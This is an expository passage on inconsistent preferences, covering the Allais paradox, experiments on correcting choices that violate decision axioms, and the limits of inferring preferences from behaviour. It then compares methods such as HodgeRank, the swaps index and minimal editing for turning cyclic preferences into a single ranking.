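Savage preferred Gamble 1 to Gamble 2 and Gamble 4 to Gamble 3, as many people do. He explained that when a large fortune is certain, a chance at a very large one doesn't seem worth even a small risk of getting nothing. Gambles 3 and 4 offer nearly the same chance of winning, so the one with the bigger prize looks better.

No utility function fits both preferences. The zero point and the unit are arbitrary, so let nothing have a utility of 0 and $500,000 a utility of 1, and write U for the utility of $2,500,000. Then:

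Gamble 1 over Gamble 2 requires 1 > 0.10U + 0.89, so U < 1.1

Gamble 4 over Gamble 3 requires 0.10U > 0.11, so U > 1.1

The axiom at fault is independence. Let A be $500,000 for certain, and let B be a gamble with a 10/11 chance of $2,500,000 and a 1/11 chance of nothing. All four gambles are mixtures of A or B with something else:

Gamble 1 = {0.11 A, 0.89 $500,000} and Gamble 2 = {0.11 B, 0.89 $500,000}

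Gamble 3 = {0.11 A, 0.89 nothing} and Gamble 4 = {0.11 B, 0.89 nothing}

Under independence the shared part makes no difference, so someone who prefers A to B should take Gambles 1 and 3, and someone who prefers B to A should take Gambles 2 and 4.

### Savage's revision and the case against it

Savage later rewrote the gambles as a lottery with 100 tickets:

| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
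|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble 1 | $500,000 | $500,000 | $500,000 |
| Gamble 2 | $0 | $2,500,000 | $500,000 |
| Gamble 3 | $500,000 | $500,000 | $0 |
| Gamble 4 | $0 | $2,500,000 | $0 |

If the winning ticket is between 12 and 100, the choice within each pair makes no difference. Savage therefore considered only tickets 1 to 11, where the two pairs are identical. He found that he preferred $500,000 to a ten-in-eleven chance of $2,500,000, so he switched to Gamble 3 and concluded that he had corrected an error. Someone more willing to take risks could use the same table to switch from Gamble 1 to Gamble 2.

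Broome has questioned whether people can reason their way to consistency just by believing that rationality requires it. Savage combined a preference about tickets 1 to 11 with indifference about the rest. Dietrich and colleagues argue that Broome's criticism doesn't apply to this reasoning, because it didn't start from a belief about rationality. However, they treat the preference as an automatic reaction to the table, much like his first answers to the list of percentages. If so, the table may have given Savage a new preference rather than revealed one he already had.

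Allais thought the original choices were reasonable. Tickets 12 to 100 make Gamble 1 safe, although they look irrelevant in the table. A person may care about that safety as a feature of the whole gamble, even though only one ticket will be drawn.

The philosopher Lara Buchak turned this idea into a rule in *Risk and Rationality* (2013). List a gamble's outcomes from worst to best, x₁ to xₙ, and let pᵢ be the chance of getting at least xᵢ. The value of the gamble is then:

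u(x₁) + r(p₂)[u(x₂) − u(x₁)] + … + r(pₙ)[u(xₙ) − u(xₙ₋₁)]

The person starts with the utility of the worst outcome and adds each possible improvement, weighted by a function r of its probability. If r(p) = p, the rule is expected utility. A cautious person gives improvements less weight than their probability, for example with r(p) = p². If U is 2, this person values Gamble 1 at 1, Gamble 2 at 0.99² + 0.10² = 0.9901, Gamble 3 at 0.0121 and Gamble 4 at 0.02. They therefore prefer Gamble 1 to Gamble 2 and Gamble 4 to Gamble 3, which are the Allais choices.

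One objection is that this person may change her mind when information arrives in stages. Suppose she takes Gamble 1 and then learns that the winning ticket is between 1 and 11. She can keep the $500,000 or swap it for a 10/11 chance of $2,500,000, which her rule values at (10/11)² × 2, or about 1.65. She will want to swap, even though taking Gamble 1 and planning to swap in that case is the same as Gamble 2, which she rejected. Anyone who makes the Allais choices will have this problem in one pair or the other unless they are indifferent between A and B. A defender can answer that people can stick to a plan, but whether they should is about as controversial as independence itself.

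Savage and Allais never settled whether the conflicting choices were mistakes. Heukelom (2014), in *A history of the Allais paradox*, attributes this to their different ideas of what an axiom is. Savage treated axioms as general characterisations, while Allais treated each one as a claim that observations could refute.

### What people do when they see the conflict

One way to identify mistakes is to show people that their choices conflict and see what they change. Only a handful of experiments have done this, according to *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk* (2026). In 1974 the psychologists Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky gave 29 people a hypothetical version of the Allais choices. Those who had violated independence then read Savage's argument, and those who had respected it read Allais's. Few changed their answers, and the Allais pattern was still the most common.

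The sample was tiny and no money was at stake, but researchers have since obtained a similar result with 147 people and real payments. At first 60 of them violated independence, and 32 of those changed their choices to satisfy it after reading Savage's argument. But 31 of the 87 who had respected the axiom switched to the Allais choices after reading Allais's argument, so the overall rate of violation stayed at about 41%. The violations were at first split fairly evenly between the Allais pattern and its reverse, for which nobody has a good argument. Afterwards 50 people made the Allais choices and only 11 made the reverse ones. Reflection seems to have removed some mistakes, but most of the Allais choices don't seem to have been mistakes.

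Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, reached a conclusion closer to Savage's with a different design. Their main experiment had three stages and 110 participants, mostly undergraduates at Ohio State University. In the first stage, participants considered six axioms, presented as rules about coloured circles that stood for unknown lotteries. For each rule, they decided whether to let it determine a choice for them or to make that choice themselves. Under transitivity, for example, someone who had picked A over B and B over C would automatically get A over C. These decisions could affect their pay.

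In the second stage, participants made 33 choices among lotteries, which the researchers had picked to provoke violations of the rules. In the third, participants saw each case where their choices conflicted with a rule they had selected. They could change the choices, drop the rule, do both or change nothing.

About 85% of participants selected each axiom on average. People who had selected an axiom violated it 30% of the time, and people who hadn't did so 24% of the time, a difference that could easily be chance. Wanting to follow a rule did not make people more likely to follow it. When they saw the conflicts, they changed their choices to fit the axiom in 47% of cases, dropped the axiom in 13% and left the conflict in place in 37%. The results varied a good deal between axioms:

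| Axiom | Selected it | Number of violations | Changed choices to fit | Dropped the axiom | Left the conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choose the same way whenever a pair recurs | 85% | 52 | 79% | 0% | 13% |
| Keep the same choice when a rejected option disappears | 83% | 63 | 78% | 2% | 19% |
| Transitivity | 83% | 41 | 66% | 5% | 17% |
| Branch independence | 82% | 22 | 55% | 0% | 41% |
| Independence | 83% | 96 | 34% | 16% | 47% |
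| Dominance | 90% | 194 | 29% | 21% | 49% |

In the remaining cases, people changed both, or changed their choices without removing the conflict. Branch independence requires a choice between two lotteries to stay the same if something else replaces the part they share. The Allais choices violate this condition, but the experiment recorded only 22 violations of it. Dominance requires people to choose a lottery if its chance of exceeding any given sum of money is always at least as good as the other lottery's.

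Nielsen and Rehbeck interpret a revised choice as the correction of a mistake, because people had more information when they revised it. This interpretation is convincing for transitivity and for choosing the same way each time, where most people changed their choices and almost nobody dropped the axiom. The evidence on independence is much weaker, since people revised their choices to satisfy it only about a third of the time.

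But reluctance to revise isn't good evidence that people reject an axiom either. Dominance was the most popular of the six axioms, and it is hard to think of a reason to violate it, yet people left violations of it in place about half the time. Dominance, independence and branch independence all involve mixtures of lotteries, and participants may have found them harder to follow. Some were probably also tired. Participants left 31% of conflicts in place at the first opportunity to revise for a given axiom and 40% at the last, although this difference could be chance. In a version where rejecting a rule cost $1, the share left in place rose from 33% to 65%.

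### What experimenter pressure could explain

Participants may select an axiom just because a researcher presents it, or change a choice just because they are shown a conflict. To test for this, Nielsen and Rehbeck included the opposite of each axiom. For example, the opposite of transitivity was that someone who prefers A to B and B to C should choose C over A. On average, only 11% of participants selected these absurd rules, so a general willingness to agree can't explain why 85% selected the real axioms.

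Pressure better explains some of the revisions. People who had selected an absurd rule and then violated it changed their choices to fit it in 20% of cases, compared with 47% for the real axioms. Some of the 47% may therefore come from a tendency to remove any inconsistency shown on the screen, though the people who select absurd rules may be unusually confused or inattentive.

The comparison is less favourable for independence. Nielsen and Rehbeck also ran an online experiment with 500 people that focused on this axiom, and 75% selected independence while 25% selected its opposite. When people's choices violated independence, they revised them to fit it 31% of the time, the same rate as for the opposite rule. The researchers attribute this partly to noisier answers online, and people who understood the instructions less well were more likely to select the opposite rule. Even when people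 do revise a choice to fit independence, the revision does not by itself show that the original choice was a mistake.

The online participants also took a test of questions with tempting wrong answers. Those with below-average scores changed their choices to fit independence 36% of the time and dropped it 17% of the time. Those with above-average scores were about equally likely to do either (27% and 30%), which doesn't fit the expectation that careful thinkers side with Savage.

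The experiment also doesn't show how often participants would have changed choices that didn't conflict with their rules, because it didn't let them revise those. Respondents in the kidney study often changed their answers to close questions without anyone pointing out a conflict, so some of the apparent corrections in this experiment may be changes of the same kind.

### Preference purification

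Many behavioural economists assume that people have consistent preferences underneath their errors. In *Nudge* (2008), the economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein argue that people make bad decisions that they would have avoided with full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive ability and complete self-control. They want public policy to make people better off by their own standards, so policymakers have to work out what people would have chosen without the errors. Gerardo Infante, Guilhem Lecouteux and Robert Sugden called this process "preference purification" in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* (2016).

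Purification is easy to justify when there is evidence of an error apart from the inconsistency itself. If a diner with a nut allergy orders a dish wrongly believing that it contains no nuts, the order is weak evidence of what the diner wants. The analyst can correct the belief and predict a different order without assuming anything about the axioms.

The difficult cases involve no factual mistake. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden object that purification treats a person as a consistent chooser inside a faulty psychological shell, and that there is no good reason to think this inner chooser exists. Suppose someone in a cafeteria takes cake when the cake is at the front of the display and fruit when the fruit is. Even with full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive ability and complete self-control, they may still want whichever is at the front. None of these improvements requires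 them to have one preference that holds for both displays.

Dietrich and colleagues add that a violation of an axiom doesn't show what went wrong. To purify a cycle of three choices, an economist would have to identify a mental error behind a particular choice. Thaler and Sunstein, like other writers, often say such errors occur when slow, deliberate thought fails to correct fast intuition, but Dietrich and colleagues point out that these writers say little about what that slow thought involves.

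Savage identified his own error and corrected it. Dietrich and colleagues accept that his reasoning was coherent but deny that it supports purification. Savage was free to form a new preference as he looked at the table, but an economist who wants to override someone's choice on the basis of their true preference needs that preference to exist already, and needs to know what it is.

Despite this objection, an inner ranking may exist in some cases. Most people in the kidney study had firm preferences about some pairs of patients, and an occasional deviation from a firm preference is probably a slip. But because of the objection, an analyst needs evidence of such a ranking in each case. Without that evidence, the analyst can keep only the comparisons on which the person's choices agree, as the economists Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel propose, or ask the person to decide.

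### Why behaviour alone cannot identify mistakes

No amount of data would settle these questions, as Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They were studying how a computer could infer people's preferences from their behavior, but their argument applies equally to a human observer.

Suppose the observer knows what a person would do in every possible situation. This complete description of behaviour is the person's policy, π. The observer wants to explain π using a reward function R and a planner p. The reward function scores each action in each situation and represents what the person wants. The planner turns those wants into actions and includes all of the person's biases. An explanation fits if p(R) = π.

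Any reward function R is consistent with the person's policy π, because the observer can suppose that the planner ignores R and produces π regardless. So no amount of observed behaviour can rule out any account of what the person wants.

Take someone who smokes every day, says they want to quit and sometimes buys nicotine patches. A sensible account is that they do want to quit but often give in to temptation. Armstrong and Mindermann describe three other accounts that fit any behaviour equally well:

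- The person is perfectly rational and wants to do exactly what they do. The reward is 1 for whatever action they take in each situation and 0 for anything else, so they want to smoke, to say that they want to quit, and to buy the patches.
- The person is perfectly anti-rational. Their wants are exactly the opposite, and they always choose what is worst by their own standards.
- The person wants nothing and acts from fixed habits.

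All three predict the same actions in every situation, so no further observation can distinguish them. Asking the person doesn't help either, because their answer is another action. Treating the answer as sincere and well informed already assumes something about the planner.

When several explanations fit equally well, people usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the explanation.

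First, if a planner and reward function fit the behaviour, a short extra program can calculate that behaviour by applying the planner to the reward function. So no explanation can be much shorter than the shortest description of the behaviour.

Second, the three odd accounts are almost that short, because each consists of a description of the behaviour plus a few lines, such as "give a reward of 1 for this action and 0 for any other". They are therefore among the simplest explanations.

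Thirdly, the sensible account is probably longer. It has to include how strong each bias is and when it operates, and behaviour alone doesn't determine these details. People who know exactly what someone did can still disagree about how much of it was irrational. Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge that this step is a conjecture. A proof would need a precise definition of "sensible", and finding one would largely solve the problem.

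Even if the conjecture is false, an observer can't use simplicity to distinguish the sensible account from its reverse, in which everything the person wants is reversed and the planner pursues the opposite of whatever goals it receives. Both accounts produce the same behaviour, and the program for the reversed one is only a couple of instructions longer. An observer who chose the wrong one would try to give the person the exact opposite of what they want.

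Armstrong and Mindermann consider several solutions to this problem. A program's length depends on the programming language, and in some language the sensible account is the shortest, but designing that language would require already knowing the right account. Counting running time as well as length doesn't solve the problem. Requiring the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex excludes the three odd accounts themselves, but it allows combinations of them, such as one in which a person acts from habit in half of all situations and is perfectly rational in the other half.

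Their poker example is less artificial. Alice holds a full house with three kings. Bob can beat it only if he has both of the remaining tens, but he is betting very confidently. Alice calls. Perhaps she wants his money and has calculated that he is unlikely to have the tens. Or perhaps she wants to flatter him by letting him win, and has judged from his confidence that he does have them. The call fits both of these opposite motives. Ordinarily we would find out which she has by watching her play other hands, but we would rely on many assumptions about how people think to interpret them. Knowing how she reached her decision could also help, if an observer could tell which parts of her thinking were about the cards and which were about Bob.

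The result is less damaging if the analyst wants only a short summary of the smoker's preferences. The account on which the smoker wants everything they do just lists their actions, much as describing each apple together with its alternative just lists the choices. Allowing only a few general features into the reward function excludes this account, and requiring a short, general planner excludes explanations based on fixed habits. But no limit on length excludes the possibility that the smoker wants the opposite and acts against those wants, because the opposite of a short list of wants is equally short. To exclude that, the analyst has to assume that people tend to pursue what they want, which no amount of behaviour can establish.

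Armstrong and Mindermann call such assumptions normative. People clearly make them about one another and often agree, which suggests that they share many of them. *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities* (Gorman and Armstrong, 2022) gives examples, including that someone who is red in the face and shouting insults is probably angry, and that this is bad; that moral values matter more than tastes; and that a person's values should exclude their unconscious prejudices. The first is hardly controversial, but the others could change a summary considerably, and many people would reject them.

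Asking people which of their own choices were irrational gives an analyst useful evidence, but the analyst still has to make assumptions about which choices are mistakes. Slovic and Tversky's participants disagreed about which of the Allais choices were rational, and some changed their minds after reading an argument. People's judgements about their own values can depend on the order of the questions, and even philosophers judge moral cases differently depending on the order in which they read them.

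### How assumptions about bias help

An observer can still infer a lot about someone's preferences from modest assumptions. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2016) showed how to infer what someone wants when they may have false beliefs or give in to temptation.

Their model of temptation is hyperbolic discounting, in which the value of a future reward falls steeply at first and then more slowly. For example, a reward d days away might be worth 1/(1 + d) of its full value. A person who discounts like this takes $100 now over $110 tomorrow, because the $110 is worth only $55 to them today. But they prefer $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days, since these are worth about $3.44 and $3.23 to them today. On day 30, they will change their mind and take the $100.

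The researchers applied this to people looking for somewhere to eat on a small grid of streets. Alice sets off for a vegetarian café by the shortest route, passes a doughnut shop and goes in. She behaves like a "naive" discounter, who doesn't foresee that being near the doughnuts will tempt her. Beth behaves like a "sophisticated" discounter, who foresees the temptation and takes a longer route to the café to avoid the shop. On a simpler model with no discounting, both routes look like random error, because each is an inefficient way to reach where the person ends up.

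False beliefs could also explain the routes. Beth may have been walking towards a noodle shop without knowing it was closed, and Alice may not have known there was a nearer branch of the doughnut shop. The method starts with a probability for each of many combinations of wants, beliefs, degrees of discounting and levels of random error. It then uses Bayes' rule to raise the probability of the combinations under which the observed route was likely.

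In one test, a person went to the doughnut shop on two occasions and took the long route to the café on a third. A count of choices would favour doughnuts, and so did a model without temptation. The full model, which includes temptation, gave a 59% probability that the person preferred the café, because the detour makes most sense as an attempt to avoid the shop. Of 50 people who saw the same three walks, 54% also thought that the person preferred the café, with a margin of error of 7 points. The two figures are close, but the margin of error includes an even split, so this is weak support for the model. There is stronger support from a separate experiment, in which 120 people who knew that the walker was well informed and usually went to the café gave their highest ratings to explanations based on temptation.

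Four assumptions allow this method to reach conclusions that behaviour alone could not:

1. People are more likely to choose options that they expect to be better. In the model, the probability of an action is proportional to e^(α × expected utility), where α ranges from 0 for random choice up to very large values for perfect choice. It is never negative, which rules out the anti-rational mirror image.
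2. People care about a few things, in this case the restaurants. The model can't explain a detour by giving the person a special desire for each step of it, and it has no type of person who acts purely from habit.
3. Departures from good planning come from a short list of causes, namely false beliefs, hyperbolic discounting and random error. If the real cause is something else, such as a wish for variety, the model has to misattribute it.
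4. What the person really wants is whatever has the higher utility before discounting. This gives the plan made at a distance authority over the desire felt outside the shop.

The fourth is the most clearly normative. Someone could accept every prediction of the model and still say that Alice really prefers doughnuts and her plan to go to the café was wishful thinking. The probability that the walker preferred the café also rose above 59% when the researchers gave high levels of random error a lower starting probability.

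Evans and colleagues tested their model against other people's judgements, which rest on much the same assumptions, and they say that finding a better standard is a priority for later work. Until there is one, an analyst can at least write down the assumptions before fitting a rule and check which conclusions depend on them. Without the assumption about temptation, the analyst would conclude that the walker in the test prefers doughnuts. An analyst who assumes that any violation of independence is an error will change one of the Allais choices, while one who allows people to care about certainty will keep both and use a rule like Buchak's. The second analyst then has to estimate that rule's extra function, r, from the same record of choices.

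## Turning conflicting preferences into one ranking

After an analyst corrects every clear mistake, the recorded preferences will usually still contain cycles. No ranking can agree with every preference in a cycle, so the analyst has to choose which to override. They can reverse as few preferences as possible, look for scores that come close to the recorded preference strengths, treat the inconsistencies as random noise, or ask the person which preferences they would rather act on.

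These methods can produce different rankings of as few as three options. Suppose someone prefers A to B by 3, B to C by 2 and C to A by 1, where the numbers are ratings of how strong each preference is, like those Lichtenstein and Slovic collected for bets.

### Reversing the fewest preferences

The analyst draws a point for each option and, for every recorded pair, an arrow from the preferred option to the other. A cycle of preferences appears as a loop of arrows. A feedback arc set is a set of arrows whose removal breaks every loop, and the minimum feedback arc set is the smallest such set. The analyst finds this smallest set, reverses the preferences in it, and ranks each option above those its arrows point to.

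In the example, reversing any one of the three preferences breaks the loop. If all three have equal weight, three rankings are equally good: A, B, C; B, C, A; and C, A, B. If stronger preferences have more weight, the analyst reverses the weakest one, C over A, and gets the ranking A, B, C. The loss is one preference out of three, or one unit of strength out of six.

The search gets much harder as options are added. Ten options have about 3.6 million possible rankings, and twenty have more than two billion billion. The problem is NP-hard, so no known method stays fast on every large record.

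Economists have a version for menus of any size. Apesteguia and Ballester (2015), in *A Measure of Rationality and Welfare*, start from a possible ranking and count, for each choice, how many options on the menu rank above the one the person took. Each of these would have to swap places with the chosen option to make the choice fit the ranking. The swaps index is the lowest average number of swaps that any ranking can achieve:

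swaps index = the smallest value, over all rankings, of Σ f(M, x) × (number of options in M ranked above x)

Here f(M, x) is the share of recorded choices in which the person faced menu M and took x. The ranking that achieves the minimum is the summary. When every menu has two options, a swap is a reversal, so this is the minimum feedback arc set again, with each preference weighted by how often the person acted on it. If the numbers in the example are counts instead of strengths, so that the person chose A over B three times, B over C twice and C over A once, the best ranking is A, B, C and the index is 1/6.

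With larger menus, an analyst can distinguish small mistakes from big ones. Suppose a long record fits one ranking of ten jams except for a single choice from all ten. If the person took their second-favourite jam, moving it to the top of the ranking takes one swap. If they took their least favourite, it takes nine. The Houtman–Maks index is the same in both cases, because the analyst discards one choice. Measures based on prices could count the first case as worse, since a jam's price need not match how much the person likes it.

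The swaps index also uses indirect evidence, which is more controversial. In an example adapted from Apesteguia and Ballester, a person makes 100 choices. They pick X over Y 49 times, Y over Z 49 times, Z over X once, and Y once from a menu of all three. The ranking with the fewest swaps is X, Y, Z, with an index of 0.02. Yet the person never picked X when Z was available, so Bernheim and Rangel's approach, which relies on direct comparisons, ranks Z above X. If the person's preferences are basically transitive, the 98 choices that together imply X over Z are much better evidence than the one choice of Z over X. But if the person is like Maurice, who has a particular reason for going mountaineering when the alternative is staying at home, the one direct choice may be the only relevant evidence.

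Apesteguia and Ballester prove that their method recovers a person's true ranking under many models in which people have one but sometimes choose wrongly. Lu and Netzer extend the result to ordinary consumer purchases, under a condition that some models violate. *Decision Making under Dual-System Thinking* (2026) shows that, under one assumption of its model of deliberation, people who deliberate more have a lower swaps index. All of these results assume an underlying ranking, so they can't show that a particular person has one.

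The method also handles indifference badly, because it allows only strict rankings. Someone who finds two options equally good and tosses a coin each time will contradict any strict ranking in half of their choices. *Measuring Stochastic Rationality* (Ok and Tserenjigmid, 2023) points out that the index therefore classifies this harmless behaviour as the least rational possible.

### Least-squares scores

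Jiang, Lim and colleagues (2008), in *Statistical Ranking and Combinatorial Hodge Theory*, use the strengths of preferences as well as their directions. Their method, HodgeRank, scores each option so that the differences between scores match the recorded strengths as closely as possible. They designed it for large collections of ratings, such as viewers' ratings of films, but it works the same way for one person's comparisons.

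For the three options, HodgeRank minimises

(s_A − s_B − 3)² + (s_B − s_C − 2)² + (s_C − s_A − 1)²

where s_A, s_B and s_C are the scores. Only the differences matter, so the scores can add up to zero. When the person has compared every pair once, each score is the total by which the option wins, minus the total by which it loses, divided by the number of options. A wins by 3 and loses by 1, which gives (3 − 1)/3 = 2/3. B gets (2 − 3)/3 = −1/3 and C gets (1 − 2)/3 = −1/3. So A comes first, and B and C tie.

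| Preference | Recorded strength | Difference in scores | Left over |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| B over C | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| C over A | 1 | −1 | 2 |

The strengths around the loop add up to 3 + 2 + 1 = 6. Differences between scores always add up to zero around a loop, because the loop ends at the score where it started. Least squares therefore has to remove 6 in total, and taking 2 from each preference gives the smallest sum of squared changes. The squares of the recorded strengths add up to 9 + 4 + 1 = 14. The squares of the score differences add up to 1 + 0 + 1 = 2, and the remaining 12 is the residual.

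Reversing the weakest preference discards one of the six units of strength and ranks B above C. Least squares fails to reproduce 86% of the squared strength and ties B and C. Neither calculation is wrong, but a method has to reproduce the strengths only if someone wants to know how much better A is than B, rather than just how the options rank.

The difference is clearer if the last preference becomes "A over C by 1". There is then no cycle, and the ranking A, B, C agrees with all three preferences, so the first method has no loss. The least-squares scores are 4/3, −1/3 and −1, which give the same ranking. But their differences are 5/3 for A over B, 2/3 for B over C and 7/3 for A over C, and they account for only about 62% of the squared strength. For the strengths to be consistent too, the person would have had to prefer A to C by 5.

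Least squares can reverse a preference even when there is no cycle. Suppose A beats both B and C by 1, and B beats C by 10. The pairwise preferences give the ranking A, B, C, but the least-squares scores are 2/3 for A, 3 for B and −11/3 for C, so B comes first. This makes sense if the strengths are accurate measurements, because the large gap between B and C is hard to reconcile with A beating C by only 1. It makes much less sense if the strengths are rough ratings the person gave on different days.

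An analyst with only yes-or-no choices can give each one a strength of 1, but the residual is then hard to interpret because even perfectly consistent choices leave one. With three options, the scores account for 89% of the squared strength of such choices. With ten options they account for 73%, and the share falls towards two-thirds as the number of options grows. This happens because the scores put the best option much further above the worst than above the second-best, while the record gives every win the same strength. A residual of 30% in such a record may therefore be no evidence of inconsistency.

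HodgeRank is fast because its computing time grows only with about the cube of the number of options. It can also handle missing comparisons by leaving them out of the sum. If a few answers might be extreme, Jiang and colleagues suggest minimising absolute errors instead of squared ones. In the three-option cycle, though, every way of taking the 6 units from the three preferences has the same total absolute error, so this version gives no basis for choosing between the three rankings.

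### Local and global cycles

HodgeRank produces scores for any record, even one that is only a cycle, so Jiang and colleagues think a ranking should come with a "certificate of reliability". They use the residual as this certificate. If the residual is small, the scores account for most of the record. If it is large, they conclude that the record has no reasonable overall ranking.

They also split the residual into two parts. The local part, called the curl, comes from cycles among three options that the person has compared pair by pair. The global part, called the harmonic flow, comes from longer loops that are inconsistent even though every such triangle is consistent. The squared sizes of the two parts add up to the squared size of the residual.

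For example, suppose someone prefers A to B, B to C, C to D and D to A, each by 1, and has never compared A with C or B with D. There are no triangles, so the whole conflict is global, and all four scores are zero. If they then say they prefer A to C by 2, the loop splits into two triangles. The first, A, B and C, is consistent because 1 + 1 = 2. The second, A, C and D, contains the whole conflict, so the analyst knows to look there.

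Jiang and colleagues suggest that if most of the residual is local, the ranking is roughly reliable for options that are far apart but not for neighbours. Their example is a group of gourmets who may not agree on an order for hamburgers, hot dogs and pizzas, or for caviar, foie gras and truffles, but who nearly all prefer the second group to the first. Suppose one person similarly prefers every luxury food to every cheap one by 2, but has a cycle with strengths of 1 within each group. HodgeRank gives each luxury food a score of 1 and each cheap food a score of −1, which keeps 36 of the 42 units of squared strength. The ties within each group are reasonable because the record doesn't settle the order there.

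A small global part is reassuring only if the whole residual is also small, or if the analyst has checked that the cycles involve options with similar scores. If a person has compared every pair, any long loop can be cut into triangles, so the global part is always zero. It is zero in the original three-option example, but the residual is still 12 units out of 14.

A large residual doesn't show that the person made mistakes either. Jiang and colleagues say that cycles may be inherent in a record and not caused by error or noise, and that even one person's preferences can form cycles if they judge options by several criteria. The shopper who chose between boxes of Christmas ornaments by the colour of one ball is an example. If her three preferences are equally strong, all three boxes score zero and the residual is 100%. The scores are then useless as a summary of her preferences, but the analyst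 can tell from the residual not to use them.

### Treating reversals as noise

Random utility models start from the idea that a person's valuation of each option varies from one occasion to the next. In the simplest kind, every option has a fixed utility, and the person compares the utilities with some random error. A common version uses the logistic curve:

probability of choosing A over B = 1 / (1 + e^−(u_A − u_B))

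If two options have equal utility, the person chooses each half the time. As the gap in utility grows, they choose the higher-utility one more often. The analyst tries different utilities and keeps the ones that make the recorded choices most probable.

Suppose someone picks A over B 80% of the time and B over C 70% of the time. The utility gaps are then about 1.39 and 0.85, which add up to about 2.23, so the model predicts that they will pick A over C about 90% of the time. The other 10% of the time, they will pick C over A without having changed their mind. If an analyst records each choice only once, the result may be a cycle, even though the person has a stable ranking.

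If the numbers in the three-option example are counts, the best-fitting model ranks the options A, B, C. In that model, the chance of choosing A over B is 73%, B over C is 60%, and A over C is 80%. The one choice of C over A is unremarkable because it had a 20% chance of happening.

| Method | Meaning of 3, 2 and 1 | Ranking | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewest reversals | Ignored | Three-way tie between A, B, C; B, C, A; and C, A, B | 1 of 3 preferences |
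| Weakest reversals | Strengths | A, B, C | 1 of 6 units of strength |
| Least squares | Strengths | A first, B and C tied | 12 of 14 units of squared strength |
| Random utility | Counts | A, B, C | 1 of 6 choices put down to noise |

Some of the disagreement comes from different interpretations of the numbers. If least squares treats them as counts of choices, each with a strength of 1, it also puts B above C. An analyst therefore has to record whether a number measures how strongly the person felt or how often they made that choice.

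Noise explains the changed answers in the kidney study better than it explains the reversals between choosing and pricing bets. With the bets, the logistic model would average the two kinds of answer into a single utility for each bet, which might not match what the person wants in either situation.

More general random utility models allow the whole ranking to vary, so that each choice follows a utility function drawn at random. Ok and Tserenjigmid argue that this is too permissive as a standard of rationality. They describe a politician who tosses a coin before every vote and acts as a committed republican or socialist depending on the result. A random utility model fits this behaviour perfectly, but most people would call it inconsistent.

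Such a model can produce a cycle in what the person usually chooses. Suppose someone follows the ranking A, B, C a third of the time, B, C, A a third of the time, and C, A, B the rest of the time. They choose A over B, B over C, and C over A two times out of three each. This violates weak stochastic transitivity, the condition that someone who chooses A over B at least half the time, and B over C at least half the time, also chooses A over C at least half the time. In data from two earlier experiments, Ok and Tserenjigmid found that the choices of 4 of 26 participants fit a random utility model but violated this condition. A good fit therefore doesn't show that a person has one underlying ranking.

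They instead treat an option as acceptable if the person chooses it nearly as often as the option they choose most often from that menu, and then check whether the acceptable options fit a consistent preference. They repeat this for every definition of "nearly". Unlike the swaps index, this approach doesn't penalise someone who tosses a coin between equally good options, and it allows for incomplete preferences.

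Chau, Gonzalez and Sejdinovic (2022) drop the assumption of a single utility function in *Learning Inconsistent Preferences with Gaussian Processes*. Their statistical model predicts the result of each comparison directly, so it can learn a cycle or find groups of comparable options. From tests on simulated and real data, they conclude that preferences which don't fit any ranking are probably very common. Such a model may predict a person's choices better than a ranking would, but someone who has to choose from a cycle still needs a way to pick one option.

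### Preserving preferences that were already consistent

In a post on the forum LessWrong, the writer niplav shows that the inconsistent part of a record of preferences often can't be repaired without changing the rest. For example, someone may have a clear ranking of fruit and another of dairy products, and contradict themselves only when comparing fruit with cheese. Removing the contradiction may still require changing one of the two clear rankings. The results haven't had the scrutiny of a journal article, but the post includes proofs, and the main ones are short enough to check by hand.

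niplav studies graphs of preferences in which some pairs may have no arrow. The method is minimal editing, which means adding or removing as few arrows as possible until the graph is a complete ranking. niplav proves that this is equivalent to removing a minimum feedback arc set and then filling in the gaps.

Suppose someone prefers D to C. They also prefer C to A and A to D, and C to B and B to D. They haven't compared A with B. There are two cycles, and both include the preference for D over C:

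D ≻ C ≻ A ≻ D and D ≻ C ≻ B ≻ D

Reversing the preference for D over C breaks both cycles, so minimal editing always reverses it. The two possible rankings are C, A, B, D and C, B, A, D. The person directly preferred D to C, and that pair was consistent on its own, but both rankings put C first and D last. Least squares also puts C above D here if all the preferences are equally strong. niplav extends the example so that every result of minimal editing breaks up a consistent set of preferences, however large the set is.

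This may not be a mistake, since two separate chains of preferences favour C over D and only one direct comparison favours D. But if the person cares much more about the choice between C and D than about the others, an analyst who only counts preferences will discard the wrong one.

niplav proves that if a person prefers every option in one group to every option in another, every ranking produced by minimal editing keeps the first group above the second. In the food example, inconsistent preferences between truffles and caviar could not put a hot dog above either of them. niplav conjectures that HodgeRank has the same property when all preferences are equally strong, and found no exception among graphs of up to five options or in random samples of graphs with up to thirteen. In the small graphs niplav tested, minimal editing also preserved more of the consistent subsets on average than HodgeRank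 did.

An analyst could return several rankings to try to avoid losing information. A set of options is a consistent subset if the person has ranked all of them without contradiction, and it is maximal if adding any other option would make it no longer consistent. The analyst could then require that each maximal consistent subset keep its order in at least one of the returned rankings. niplav proves that the number of rankings this requires sometimes grows exponentially.

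The proof stacks cycles on top of one another. Take n groups of three options, with a cycle inside each group, and suppose the person prefers everything in a higher group to everything in a lower one. A maximal consistent subset contains exactly two options from each group, because all three would form a cycle. There are three ways to choose the pair in each group, so there are 3ⁿ maximal consistent subsets. But any single ranking agrees with at most two of the three preferences in each cycle, so it can preserve at most 2ⁿ of the subsets. Preserving all of them therefore takes at least

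3ⁿ / 2ⁿ = 1.5ⁿ

rankings. With 30 options this is at least 58 rankings, and with 120 options it is about 11 million. Since any method would have to write out all of these rankings, no fast method can meet the requirement in general.

The analyst could describe the preferences in this example in a few lines by listing the groups in order and noting that each contains an unresolved cycle. niplav points out that such a compact description exists here but suspects that some graphs don't have one. The person could also settle each cycle separately by answering one question about it, which is much easier than choosing among millions of complete rankings.

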